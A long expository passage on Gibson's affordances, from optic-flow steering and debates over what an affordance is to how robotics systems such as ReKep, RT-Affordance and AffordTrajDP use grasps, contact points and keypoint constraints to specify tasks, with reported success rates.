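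Steering along a corridor can work in the same way. As an animal moves forwards, the things around it appear to stream past, and psychologists call this pattern optic flow. A point at distance $d$ and at an angle $\beta$ from the direction of travel moves across the view at the rate

$$\dot\beta = \frac{V\sin\beta}{d}.$$

For a wall directly to one side this is $V/d$, so the nearer wall appears to move past faster. An animal that keeps the flow equal on both sides stays in the middle of the corridor without measuring the distance to either wall. Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues trained honeybees to fly down a corridor with striped walls and then moved the stripes on one side. The bees shifted away from the wall whose stripes were passing faster until the two rates were equal. People walking on a treadmill through a virtual hallway did the same.

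In *Ecological Robotics* (1998), Andrew Duchon, Warren and Leslie Kaelbling gave this rule to a mobile robot. An obstacle on the robot's left makes the flow on that side faster, so the robot turns right. Warren reports that this works very well for avoiding obstacles. The robot didn't need a map of the room or a list of positions to visit.

The moving stripes also show how the rule can fail. Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 m/s down a corridor 2 m wide, and the left wall moves backwards at 0.5 m/s. The flow on the left is now twice what it would be at the same distance from a still wall, so the robot balances the two sides by moving to 1.33 m from the left wall and 0.67 m from the right one. It is following the rule but is no longer in the middle. A stream of people walking the other way in a hospital corridor could have the same effect.

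Animals don't rely on this relation alone. Honeybees sometimes follow a single wall by keeping its flow constant, and people also use the lines where the walls meet the floor. Warren and colleagues found that people walking towards a single target in the dark head for where they see it, but use optic flow more when the scene contains more textured surfaces and posts. Using several relations makes an animal's steering more reliable, so a designer who copied only one would leave out part of how the animal succeeds.

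### What kind of thing an affordance is

Ecological psychologists agree on most of these results but not on what an affordance is. Michael Turvey and others think it is a disposition of the environment, like the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, and dissolves when it meets water. A stair is climbable even when nobody is there, and someone with the matching ability can climb it. In Turvey's formal version from 1992, a stair has a property $p$ and a person has a property $q$. If the two together have a new property $r$, the climbing, that neither has alone, then $p$ is an affordance and $q$ is the matching effectivity.

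Thomas Stoffregen replied in 2003 that the affordance belongs to the pair. The height of the step is a fact about the stair and the length of the leg is a fact about the person, but whether the person can climb the stair is a fact about both together. Anthony Chemero's version from the same year can be written as

$$\text{Affords-climbing}(\text{feature}, \text{ability}),$$

which is a relation in the same sense as "taller than". Chemero puts an ability where others put a body measurement because abilities can fail. Salt always dissolves under the right conditions, but a person who can climb stairs may still trip on them, and Chemero thinks the comparison with dispositions leaves no room for this.

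Turvey can accept Warren's ratios as describing which bodies a stair is climbable for, although they may seem to favour relations because a ratio needs a number from each side. *Affordances, Part 2* (2010), a blog post on the dispute, mentions the ratios as one source of confusion. *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* (Malo and Prié, 2024) describes difficulties with the relational view, including one about learning. If an affordance exists only in relation to an ability, it is unclear how a child who can't yet climb could notice that a stair is climbable. Critics also say that the relational view doesn't explain how anyone perceives a relation. One proposed compromise treats affordances as dispositions when the subject is a whole species in its habitat and as relations when it is one individual with particular skills. Malo and Prié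 find no consensus and attribute this partly to theorists paying little attention to experiments.

Whether an affordance is a disposition or a relation affects which changes can satisfy a goal. Suppose a household robot's goal is for the garden step to be climbable by Anna, who has a weak knee. If climbability is a disposition of the step, the robot should change the step, for example by putting a lower block in front of it. If climbability is a relation between Anna and the step, the robot could also improve Anna's ability to climb by bringing her a walking stick or offering an arm. A designer who wanted only the block would have to specify that in the goal.

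The definitions also differ about what happens when Anna is out. On Turvey's view the step can stay climbable all day, so the robot can be judged on it at any time. On Stoffregen's view it is less clear what the robot would be maintaining, because half of the pair is missing, and the designer would have to specify that the step should be climbable whenever she returns. If abilities can fail, one stumble doesn't prove that the robot has failed, so the goal also needs to include how often Anna should be able to manage the step. Both sides could use the same measurements of the step and her legs, so the dispute mainly changes what else the designer has to specify.

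### Is anything perceived directly?

In 1981 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the most influential attack on Gibson's theory. They argued that "direct" perception explains nothing unless something limits what an animal can perceive directly. Without such a limit, a psychologist could explain how people recognise shoes by saying that they detect a complicated pattern specific to shoes. The same explanation would work for anything people recognise.

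Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed that only the senses' responses to light are direct. Light from a surface may be a reliable sign of the surface, but they thought an animal still has to infer the surface from the light, using what it already knows about how the two are related. They added that seeing a thing is different from seeing it *as* something. For example, a lost sailor can see the Pole Star without recognizing it as the Pole Star, and so still not know which way is north.

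Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and Mace replied the same year that natural laws provide the missing limit. An animal can directly perceive a property only if a law connects that property to a pattern in the light, sound or other energy around it. These laws must hold throughout the animal's habitat, but not necessarily everywhere in the universe. According to Lobo and colleagues, this group defended a particularly strict version in which each property of the environment corresponds to exactly one pattern, and each pattern to one perception. The laws of optics connect a gap's width to the angles in the formula above, but no law connects being a shoe to a pattern of light.

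The reply answers the charge that the theory rules nothing out, because it requires researchers to name the pattern and show that perception follows it, as Warren and Whang did with the false floor. But this requirement may leave much of everyday life outside the theory. For example, a robot that fetches people's coffee needs to know whose mug is whose, and nothing in the light that a mug reflects has a lawful connection with whose mug it is.

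The reply is weaker against the charge that perception involves inference. People in the false-floor experiment had to know, in some sense, how wide their shoulders were relative to their eye height. Critics can call what ecological psychologists term calibration knowledge, but Warren objects to that word. Using a borrowed analogy, he says a fish needs a body that suits the water but doesn't need to know hydrodynamics. He accepts that someone could describe the regularities of a habitat as prior probabilities in a statistical model, as long as they don't conclude that the animal has beliefs about them.

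In *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, Liao and Holz (2025) argue that people infer affordances. They distinguish external affordances, the actions that are physically possible, from internal affordances, the person's estimates of them. A person can make an estimate by recognizing features that a mug shares with things they have grasped before, or by imagining moving through a narrow door to see whether they get stuck. Each internal affordance comes with a confidence that the action will succeed and a predicted utility, which is how good its result would be. Someone may be sure they could tap a stranger on the head but decide not to because they expect it to go badly.

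This account easily explains why people think they can do things they can't, and overlook things they can. It also includes learning, in which people act, see what happens and revise both numbers. With practice they rely more on recognition and less on imagined movement, which would explain why familiar affordances feel direct. However, Liao and Holz support their theory with thought experiments, and a theory with an internal model and adjustable estimates can fit many results. The false-floor experiment doesn't rule it out, because a person who inferred the width of a gap from a mistaken eye height would make the same error.

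Whether perception is direct matters less for a robot than it does in psychology, because a designer can use a simple visual ratio where one works and an internal simulation where it doesn't. Predicted utility is the part of Liao and Holz's theory that matters more for goals. In their account, a person chooses among affordances by the value of the results, so outcomes determine what the person does.

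### From controlling movement to giving goals

The animals in Gibson's account already have something to do. A fielder who wants to catch a ball runs so that its angle of elevation keeps rising steadily, while someone with no interest in the game can watch the same ball and stand still. An affordance that is merely available also differs from an invitation, which draws an agent to act. Ecological psychology has a detailed account of how animals carry out an activity, but offers much less on how one agent could give an activity to another.

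The robot in the corridor shows what is missing. If it stops moving, the optic flow is zero on both sides and therefore balanced, so a robot whose only goal was to balance the flow could achieve it by staying still. Keeping the relation steady is useful only if something else makes the robot move, and a designer who wanted it to deliver coffee would still have to specify where. Roboticists have mostly borrowed other parts of the theory. Ugur (2010) lists among them the ideas that affordances are relative to the agent and that they let it avoid unnecessary perception, but neither is a way of setting a goal.

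The experiments help a designer who has already decided on a relation and needs a number for it. For a cleaning robot that should leave a doorway passable, a multiple of each resident's shoulder width is a better rule than a fixed gap, but the right multiple is not obvious. For shoulders 45 cm wide, Warren and Whang's judgement experiment gives a gap of 52 cm, and their walking experiment gives 59 cm, the width below which people start to turn their shoulders. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define such critical points in very different ways, which makes studies hard to compare. The designer still has to decide whether a resident should be able to get through at all or get through without turning while carrying a tray, because shoulder measurements cannot settle that choice.

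The information that Warren describes is suited to judging what the perceiver's own body can do. People can judge gaps against their eye height because they have learned how it compares with the width of their own shoulders. The cleaning robot can likewise use the height of its camera, 20 cm above the floor, and learn from a few collisions which gaps it fits through. But collisions won't teach it how wide the resident is. To keep the doorway passable for her, it has to measure her or get her width from someone, and then work out what she can do.

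## Robots whose tasks are given as grasps, poses and spatial constraints

Engineers were defining robot tasks as relations long before language models could write them. A task might be to keep a tool at right angles to a surface, hold a teapot by its handle or line up its spout with a cup. Recent systems that use such relations usually outperform robots that get only an instruction or a picture of the goal. In most of these systems, however, the task is set in some other way, and the relation helps the robot carry it out. The word "affordance" also now has several meanings that Gibson did not intend.

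### Constraints written by hand and contacts learned from video

One long-standing method is iTaSC ("instantaneous task specification using constraints"), which engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed in the 2000s. An engineer attaches coordinate frames to the robot and the objects around it, then writes constraints on how these frames may move relative to each other. The constraints can leave some movements free. A robot carrying a mug of coffee, for example, must not tip it forwards or sideways, which fixes two of the six ways a rigid object can move. The robot can choose the other four, so it may turn the mug around or take any path. Orocos' *What is iTaSC?*, the project's introduction, explains that a program called a skill coordinates several such specifications, for example when the robot goes from reaching for the mug to lifting it.

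Writing constraints by hand for every task is slow, so researchers have also tried to learn where and how to touch things from videos of people. In *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023) trained a network called VRB on first-person videos. For each video, a program found the moment when a hand first touched an object, marked the points of contact and followed the hand from there. It then transferred the contact points and the hand's path to an earlier frame with no hand visible. The network therefore learned to predict, from a picture of a closed door, where someone would take hold of it and which way they would pull.

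Two kinds of robot used these predictions to collect practice data for eight tasks, such as opening a drawer or lifting a lid. Robots that imitated the best of this data succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% for the next best way of predicting contacts. The predicted contact points suggested where to pull, but Bahl and colleagues specified the tasks with goal images, such as a picture of the open door. They ranked a robot's attempts by how closely the result matched the goal image, and one of their measures blanked the robot out of the picture.

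### Turning an instruction into relations

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, came closer to making relations the task itself. ReKep stands for "relational keypoint constraints", and a vision-language model writes them in place of an engineer. The system works as follows:

1. Two vision models divide the camera image into objects and pick out a few distinctive points on each, such as the handle and spout of a teapot. These points are the keypoints, and a depth camera locates each of them in three dimensions.
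2. The program numbers the keypoints on the image and sends it to the VLM GPT-4o with an instruction such as "pour the tea". GPT-4o splits the task into stages and writes constraints for each stage as short Python functions.
3. A solver looks for a gripper position and orientation that satisfies the constraints at the end of the current stage, and then for a path that leads there.
4. The robot starts moving. Cameras follow the keypoints 20 times a second, and the solver updates its answer about ten times a second.

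Each constraint is a function $f(k)$ of the positions $k$ of the keypoints, and the relation holds when $f(k) \le 0$. A sub-goal constraint has to hold at the end of a stage, and a path constraint has to hold all the way through it. Suppose the spout should be 10 cm above the opening of the cup, give or take 1 cm. With all positions in centimetres, GPT-4o could write

$$f(k) = \lVert k_{\text{spout}} - (k_{\text{cup}} + (0, 0, 10)) \rVert - 1.$$

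If the cup's opening is at (50, 20, 10), the spout must come within 1 cm of (50, 20, 20). If someone then slides the cup 15 cm along the table, the target becomes (65, 20, 20) without anyone changing the goal.

To find where the gripper should go, the solver works on the problem

$$\min_{e}\ \lambda(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(k) \le 0 \ \text{ for every sub-goal constraint } f,$$

where $e$ is the gripper's pose, meaning its position and orientation. The cost $\lambda(e)$ adds up penalties for collisions, for poses that the arm can't reach and for moving further than necessary. The solver also has to predict how the keypoints will move with the gripper. It assumes that anything in the gripper moves rigidly with it and that everything else stays still, which only has to be roughly true for a tenth of a second.

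The actual program also treats the constraints as penalties, with large weights. The solver therefore minimises a single number, much as ContactHandover picks the grasp with the highest score.

### Pouring tea in three stages

Pouring tea takes three stages in ReKep. Huang and colleagues describe suitable constraints for them in the prompt that they give to GPT-4o:

- *Grasp.* At the end of the stage, the gripper is at the teapot's handle.
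- *Align.* At the end of the stage, the spout is 10 cm above the cup's opening. Throughout the stage, the robot keeps hold of the teapot and keeps it upright.
- *Pour.* At the end of the stage, the spout is 5 cm above the opening and the teapot is tilted. Throughout the stage, the spout stays directly above the cup.

If a path constraint stops holding, the robot returns to an earlier stage whose constraints it can still satisfy. For example, if someone moves the cup during pouring, the robot should level the teapot and line it up with the cup again. If someone takes the teapot away, the robot should grasp it again. The robot corrects a relation as it moves instead of following a fixed plan, like the fielder who keeps the ball's apparent motion steady.

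Few of these constraints involve the robot's body, though. GPT-4o's instructions are to refer to the gripper's position only in grasping stages. The constraints on the spout and the cup would also apply if a person were holding the teapot, so they are outcome goals that describe a relation between two objects. Even in the grasping stage, the constraints represent the gripper as a single point, without width or fingers. A separate grasp detector proposes grasps that suit the gripper, and the robot uses the one closest to the handle's keypoint.

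It is also easy to leave something out of a relation. Suppose the keypoints on the handle and the spout are at the same height when the teapot is upright, and GPT-4o requires them to stay level. An upside-down teapot also satisfies this constraint, for the same reason that LLM-Handover could present mugs upside down. ReKep's penalty for unnecessary movement would normally stop the robot from turning the teapot over, but the written goal doesn't rule it out. A third keypoint on the lid would fix the problem.

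None of the constraints involve tea. The experimenter counted a trial as a success if the teapot stayed upright until the pouring stage and ended up tilted with its spout over the cup, so a robot could succeed with an empty teapot.

### How often ReKep succeeds

Huang and colleagues tested ReKep on seven real tasks, ten times each. It succeeded in 44.3% of trials with constraints from GPT-4o and in 68.6% with constraints written by people. VoxPoser, an earlier system in which a language model maps out where the gripper should go, succeeded in 10%. On the tea task, ReKep succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with GPT-4o's constraints and in 8 with human-written ones, while VoxPoser never succeeded. When someone moved the objects during three of the tasks, ReKep's overall success rate was 26.7% with GPT-4o's constraints and 46.7% with human-written ones.

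Almost half of the failures disappeared when people, rather than GPT-4o, specified the constraints, which gives a rough measure of how much went wrong in specifying the task. GPT-4o's difficulty with tea can't have been in thinking of the constraints, because its prompt already contained them in words. It had to attach them to the right points in a real scene, and Huang and colleagues report that common errors included missing keypoints and references to the wrong ones. The largest share of failures came from the program that tracked the keypoints, which often lost track of them when the arm or another object blocked the view. The solver caused relatively few, since most problems had many acceptable solutions.

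The best evidence for specifying the task as relations comes from a test in simulation. Huang and colleagues compared ReKep with a policy that had learned to pour tea by imitating 100 demonstrations, and ran each for 100 trials per condition. When the objects were in familiar positions, the imitation policy succeeded in 93% of trials and ReKep in 75%. In new positions, the imitation policy's success rate fell to 31%, compared with 68% for ReKep, and with new objects it fell to 14%, compared with 72%. The spout has to be above the cup whichever teapot is used, but a policy trained on one teapot may have learned movements that suit only that one.

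GPT-4o could not handle longer tasks, so Huang and colleagues had to choose the keypoints and write the constraints themselves for a ten-stage task in which the robot prepared a breakfast tray. They expected models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, to do better in the same system.

Later work has changed where the constraints come from or how they are used. In *EmboAlign* (2026), a VLM still writes functions that must be at most zero, but the program uses them to choose the most plausible of several generated videos of the task. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) describes a method that infers the constraints from videos of people instead of using a VLM. It assumes that the people's movements are about as good as the constraints allow. This avoids errors in the prompt, but makes the robot's goal depend on what the people in the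 videos happened to do.

*Forecast-aware Gaussian Splatting for Predictive 3D Representation in Language-Guided Pick-and-Place Manipulation* (2026) criticizes ReKep and similar systems for never constructing a picture of the finished scene, which makes it hard to judge the result before the robot acts. Defenders of outcome goals would share this criticism. A person looking at a list of constraints on numbered points might well miss that they allow an upside-down teapot, which would be obvious in a picture.

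### Gripper poses at key moments

Nasiriany, Kirmani and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Affordance*, described a task more simply, as the poses that the gripper should take at important moments. They call this an affordance plan and write it as

$$q = (e_{t_1}, e_{t_2}, \dots, e_{t_n}),$$

where $e_t$ is the gripper's pose at time $t$. The important moments are those when the gripper opens or closes, and the end of the task. To pick up a kettle, for example, the robot needs one pose in which its fingers close on the handle and another in which it holds the kettle in the air.

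A program can extract these poses from recordings of a robot. It draws an outline of the gripper in each pose on the camera image, using a different colour for each moment. A policy learns to imitate the recorded movements. For a new task, a person can mark the poses on the image, or a second model can predict them from the instruction. The policy also always receives the instruction, because Nasiriany and colleagues were concerned that the poses alone might not make the task clear.

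They compared this system with RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They also tested a version of RT-2 that received a goal image instead of an instruction. The table shows success rates from five trials per object or task.

| Tasks | Instruction only | Goal image | Instruction and predicted poses | Instruction and poses from a person |
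|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping five kinds of object | 28% | 24% | 68% | 76% |
| Six other tasks, such as turning a tap | 3% | Not tested | 70% | 70% |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 38 of 55 trials (69%) with predicted poses and in 8 of 55 (15%) with instructions alone. Five trials are too few to judge any single object, but this difference is far too large to be chance. RT-2 usually found the right object but gripped it in the wrong place, such as the middle of a dustpan. Telling it to pick up the dustpan by the handle didn't help.

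The poor result for goal images is more surprising, because each one was a photograph of the robot already holding the object in the air, which showed exactly how the gripper should hold it. The policy couldn't use this information, often because it failed to turn the gripper far enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network follows an outlined pose more easily than a whole photograph, but it doesn't show that a pose can specify anything that a picture of the robot in the final state can't.

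The pose predictions also relied on extra data. Nasiriany and colleagues spent about three hours photographing objects, including the kinds used in the grasping test, and labelling 750 images with suitable poses. Without these images, the share of predicted grasps that people judged usable fell from 77% to 24%. Robots succeeded just as often when a person supplied the poses, but that person had already worked out how to hold the object.

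### Contact points that move with the object

A pose marked on the first image is out of date as soon as someone moves the kettle. Wu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AffordTrajDP*, tackled this problem with a contact point that travels with the object. Their system looks up the most similar object in its memory, finds the known contact point on it and locates the matching point on the new object. A second network predicts the object's next few poses. The system then calculates where the contact point will be $k$ steps from now as

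$$p_{t+k} = T_{t+k}\, c,$$

where $c$ is the contact point in coordinates fixed to the object and $T_{t+k}$ is the object's predicted pose. If a mug slides and turns, the point on its handle slides and turns with it. A policy that imitates demonstrations receives the moving point along with its other inputs.

On six simulated tasks from ManiSkill3, AffordTrajDP succeeded in 70.0% of trials. DP3, a policy given only the shapes in the scene, succeeded in 52.2%. AffordDP, which adds a contact point but doesn't update it, reached 57.8%, and SPOT, which predicts the object's motion without a contact point, reached 62.1%. On a real UR7e arm, AffordTrajDP succeeded in 72.5% of trials, compared with 55.8% for AffordDP. The hardest task was plugging in a USB connector. AffordTrajDP succeeded in 11 of 30 trials, and the two best alternatives succeeded in 3 each.

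Wu and colleagues also added one piece of information at a time to DP3 on another real arm. Each figure in the table comes from 180 trials.

| Information added to DP3 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| The centre of the object | 38.9% |
| A contact point | 47.2% |
| The object's predicted motion | 40.6% |
| A contact point that moves with the object | 66.1% |

The contact point alone improved the success rate by about 12 points and the predicted motion alone by about 6, but together they improved it by 31. This supports the ecological psychologists' idea that an agent acts well by keeping track of a relation while it moves. However, Wu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task on demonstrations of that task. The robot uses the contact point to find where to hold a cube, but it stacks that cube on another one because of the demonstrations.

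### Several right places to touch

Most of these methods pick out one place to touch, but several may suit the instruction, such as the handles of three mugs in a kitchen. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance2Action*, labelled every region that fits a given instruction in 5,000 everyday scenes, and 77.2% of the scenes had at least two such regions. They counted a region if it looked reachable and touching it would advance the task, though a particular robot might not be able to reach it.

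They trained a model to find such regions from an image and an instruction, then highlighted the model's most confident region in the images given to a robot policy. On ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-Object, this raised the success rate from 87.8% to 94.4%. A real arm succeeded in 26 of 40 trials with highlighting and 22 without, a difference too small to mean much.

Inaccurate highlighting can also hurt a policy's performance. Liu and colleagues tested another method, UAD, which marks regions with a blurred heatmap that often spreads over irrelevant parts of the scene. Policies given these heatmaps succeeded in 74.4% of simulated trials and 16 of the 40 real ones, less often than policies given no affordances.

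When an instruction doesn't make clear which object is meant, picking the most confident region also selects the object. If someone asks for their mug and there are three mugs, all three handles are good places to grip, but only one belongs to that person's mug. A more accurate map of handles wouldn't help the robot choose the right one.

### Carrying relations from people to robots

Videos of people are much cheaper to collect than recordings of robots, but human hands look and move differently from grippers. *AffordanceWAM* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses affordances to learn from both. Its model predicts how the video of a scene will continue, which movements the robot should make, and maps of the object and region that matter for the task. A drawer's handle is in the same place whether a person or a robot is about to pull it, so videos of both can train the model to predict the maps.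 Only recordings of robots train the part that chooses movements.

You and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without human videos, and with and without the maps. These are their success rates on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks:

| Training data | Without affordance maps | With affordance maps |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings only | 57.3% | 63.7% |
| Robot recordings and human videos | 55.1% | 69.4% |

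Training on human videos slightly worsened the robot's performance without the maps but clearly improved it with them. This pattern is probably real, because it also appeared on a second simulated benchmark and the results are averages over three separately trained models. The full model and a rival called Cosmos Policy were also tested on five simple tasks with a real robot, after both had trained on 50 demonstrations per task. The full model succeeded in 74.7% of trials and Cosmos Policy in 42.7%. In You et al.'s account of the maps, "language specifies task intent" and the affordance connects this intent to places in the scene.

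Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLoAF*, went further and trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, for its tasks without any demonstrations from robots. A person did each task with an iPhone on their chest. Software worked out the movements of their torso and hands, converted them into movements for the robot and painted robot hands over the human ones in the video. It also calculated the pose of each hand relative to the object,

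$$T_{\text{rel}} = T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\, T_{\text{hand}},$$

where the two poses on the right are in the same outside coordinates. If the hand and the object both move half a metre to the left, the relative pose stays the same. The robot can calculate it in the same way from its own hand, and this relation is what Zeng and colleagues call a hand-object affordance.

Zeng and colleagues tested four tasks, such as putting a packet of tissues in a low bin, and gave up to 100 points for progress in each trial. For a robot trained on human demonstrations, adding relative poses raised the average score from 53.2 to 73.1. A robot trained through remote control scored 74.4 without relative poses. They emphasise how close 73.1 and 74.4 are, since human demonstrations took about a quarter as much working time. But the robot trained through remote control scored 86.3 when it also received relative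 poses, so robot demonstrations still had a clear advantage when both robots had them.

The policy used the relative pose as an input, not a target. The pose described where the robot's hands were at that moment, and the robot learned where to move them next from the demonstrations and the instruction. These results show that a robot benefits from knowing its body's pose relative to an object, but they do not show whether such a relation would make a good goal.

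### What "affordance" has come to mean

These systems use one word for quite different things, and the task usually comes from somewhere else.

| System | What "affordance" refers to | What sets the task |
|---|---|---|
| VRB | A contact point and the hand's path after contact | A goal image |
| RT-Affordance | Gripper poses at important moments | An instruction, sometimes with poses from a person |
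| AffordTrajDP | A contact point that moves with the object | Demonstrations of one task |
| Affordance2Action | A region of the image | An instruction |
| AffordanceWAM | Maps of the object and region to act on | An instruction |
| EgoLoAF | The current pose of a hand relative to an object | An instruction and demonstrations of one task |

ReKep is not in the table because Huang and colleagues don't call their constraints affordances, although relations define the task more in ReKep than in any other system discussed here.

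An affordance in Gibson's sense depends on the actor's body, but a contact point or a highlighted region stays the same whether the robot has a large gripper, a small one or none. Bahl and colleagues quote Gibson at the start of their paper and point out that a chair affords sitting only if someone can sit on it. They then present their representation as better for being "agnostic to the morphological differences across robots". This suits their purpose, since the same predictions can serve two different robots. But the representation leaves out the robot's body, so motion planning has to account for it later.

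EgoLoAF does include the body, because the relative pose involves a hand. But a hand also has a pose relative to a wall, which it could never pick up. Gibson asked whether the hand could grasp the thing, and we can't tell that from the relative pose. RT-Affordance is closer to Gibson's idea in one respect, because its poses belong to a specific gripper and show an action that someone expects to work.

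Some of the newest work considers the robot's body again, for practical reasons. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes objects that people had correctly marked as graspable but that were too wide for a robot's gripper. The same robot could grasp them with its gripper in a wider configuration. This is a real-hardware version of Gibson's ten-inch cube example, and the paper likewise concludes that affordances marked by people are not properties of the object alone. A model given information about the gripper made better predictions, and it needed examples of failed grasps to learn which marked regions the gripper could not reach.

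*ART* (2026) describes a system that converts a map of where people would touch an object into a map for a gripper with two parallel jaws. The system succeeded in 86.5% of 480 trials on a real robot, the best result among the methods compared. It was designed for this one type of gripper, and the paper proposes a version that adapts to any gripper as a further step. Defenders of outcome goals can cite this limitation to support their argument that a goal defined by where the fingers go has to be changed for a different gripper.

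### Success at the assigned task

The percentages all measure how often a robot did what the researchers had decided it should do, not whether that was the right task to give it. Most of these robots also learned by imitating demonstrations, so they had little opportunity to search for loopholes in a goal.

The researchers often judged success by a different standard from the one they gave the robot. ReKep folded a sweater by aligning pairs of keypoints in a certain order, but each trial was judged by its outcome. It counted as a success if the sweater ended up covering no more than half its original area, however it was folded. Huang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes left out steps the experimenter had expected, and remarked that the right way to fold clothes is often a matter of preference. A robot could therefore satisfy all its constraints and pass the test, but still fold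 the sweater in a way its owner dislikes.

Zeng and colleagues gave points for the method as well as the result. In the task with the low bin, the robot earned 25 points each for grasping the tissues, turning towards the bin, squatting and placing the tissues inside, so it could score 75 while still holding the tissues. The scores are useful for comparing policies that share the same stages, but they don't measure the percentage of tissues that reached the bin.

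*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports a test in which the relation is part of the assigned task. The robot has to pick up an object in a way that suits a purpose, following instructions such as "pick up the mug to give to someone" or "pick up the hot pan". No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time. Success rates nearly doubled when the researchers ignored where the robot had gripped the object, so in almost half of the apparent successes the robot was holding the object in the wrong place, an error that checking only whether the object was lifted would miss.

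Adding "by the handle" to "pick up the pan" made little difference to how well the policies did. Two years earlier, RT-2 had also failed to follow a similar instruction about the dustpan. For these policies, stating the right relation in words was not enough to make the robot act on it.

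## Affordances as a limit on action, with the goal set by something else

Most systems that use grasps or contact points take their task from an instruction, a picture or demonstrations, and some researchers think they should. In their view, affordances determine what a robot can do, and a reward, an instruction or a person determines what it should do. A robot that considers only feasible actions can learn and plan faster, but this limit doesn't correct a wrong goal. The agent that flipped the Lego block, for example, chose a feasible action.

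### Looking up an action by its effect

Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, developed an early version of this view for robots, because they thought that none of the psychologists' definitions gave them enough to control one. They define an affordance as a relation of the form

$$(\text{effect}, (\text{entity}, \text{behaviour})).$$

The entity is the thing the robot acts on, as its sensors register it. The behaviour is one of the robot's control programs, and the effect is the change the robot observes afterwards. After lifting a black can with its right hand, a robot can store the result as (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)).

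The robot can't use one such record to predict what will happen with other cans, so Şahin and colleagues propose that it merge records with the same effect. Once it has lifted a black can and a blue one, the robot can ignore colour and expect that it can lift a green can too. If it can also lift cans with its left hand, it can merge the two behaviours and switch hands when its right arm breaks. Even quite different pairs of object and behaviour can share an effect. Walking along a road and swimming across a river, for example, both get the robot from one place to another.

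Merging works only if the robot recognises that two effects are the same. When it lifts a blue can, a blue patch rises in the camera image, and when it lifts a red can, a red patch rises. The robot has to work out that the colour of the patch doesn't matter before it can group the cans. Şahin and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and leave it unsolved.

The goal is the desired effect. The robot looks up the pairs that produce that effect, but the formalism doesn't determine which effect the robot should produce. The same records would work whether someone wants the can lifted or knocked over.

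*Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences* (2024) adds the robot to the relation. If one robot moves a block by pushing it and another by pulling it, their records show the same effect but different behaviours. Defenders of outcome goals could point out that the outcome again stays the same when the robot changes.

### Formal intents and affordances

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, put a similar idea into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. An action has to succeed at something to count as possible, so they begin by defining its formal intent. The intent $I_a(s)$ is the distribution of next states that action $a$ should produce when the agent takes it in state $s$. The agent satisfies the intent to degree $\varepsilon$ if

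$$d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad d(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

The distance $d$ is 0 if the action does exactly what it should and 1 if the intended and actual results never overlap. The affordances are then the pairs of states and actions that pass this test:

$$\mathcal{AF} = \{(s,a) : d\big(I_a(s), P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid one cell at a time. Suppose the intent of "go left" is to end up in the next cell to the left, but some cells have slippery floors, where the agent fails to move one time in ten.

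| Where the agent is | What "go left" does | Distance from the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | Always reaches the next cell | 0 |
| Slippery floor | Reaches it 90% of the time | 0.1 |
| Next to a wall on its left | Never moves | 1 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ordinary and slippery cells afford going left, but the cell by the wall doesn't. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, only the ordinary cells do. With $\varepsilon = 1$, every action counts as an affordance, including walking into walls. The result also depends on the intent. If the intent is only to end up in a different cell, moves in all four directions count as affordances wherever no wall blocks them.

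The definition deliberately leaves out whether the agent should act. In one of Khetarpal and colleagues' examples, a coffee machine affords making coffee because using it reliably leads to having coffee, but drinking the coffee might have a negative reward for an agent that has to sleep soon. They keep the reward separate so that affordances learned for one task can help with another. The agent's model therefore still contains the original reward function, along with any mistakes in it.

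The intent is a distribution over states, so this kind of affordance doesn't obviously express more than a goal over states can. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that a person or a planner could supply the intent, or that the agent could learn it, but in their experiments they specified the intents in advance.

### The cost of assuming that actions work

An agent can use intents to simplify its planning. It replaces the true transition probabilities with the intended ones, and so plans as if every action did what it should. This gives it a slightly wrong picture of the world, and Khetarpal and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward it can lose as a result:

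$$\lVert V^{\pi_I} - V^* \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\varepsilon\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\pi_I}$ is the true value of the policy that looks best in the simplified model, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward. The left side is the loss from the worst starting state.

The bound comes from adding up the errors at each step. No state can be worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by a total of $\varepsilon$, the computed value of a step is off by at most $\varepsilon\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. These errors accumulate over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which gives the second factor of $1-\gamma$ in the denominator. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the computed value can be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

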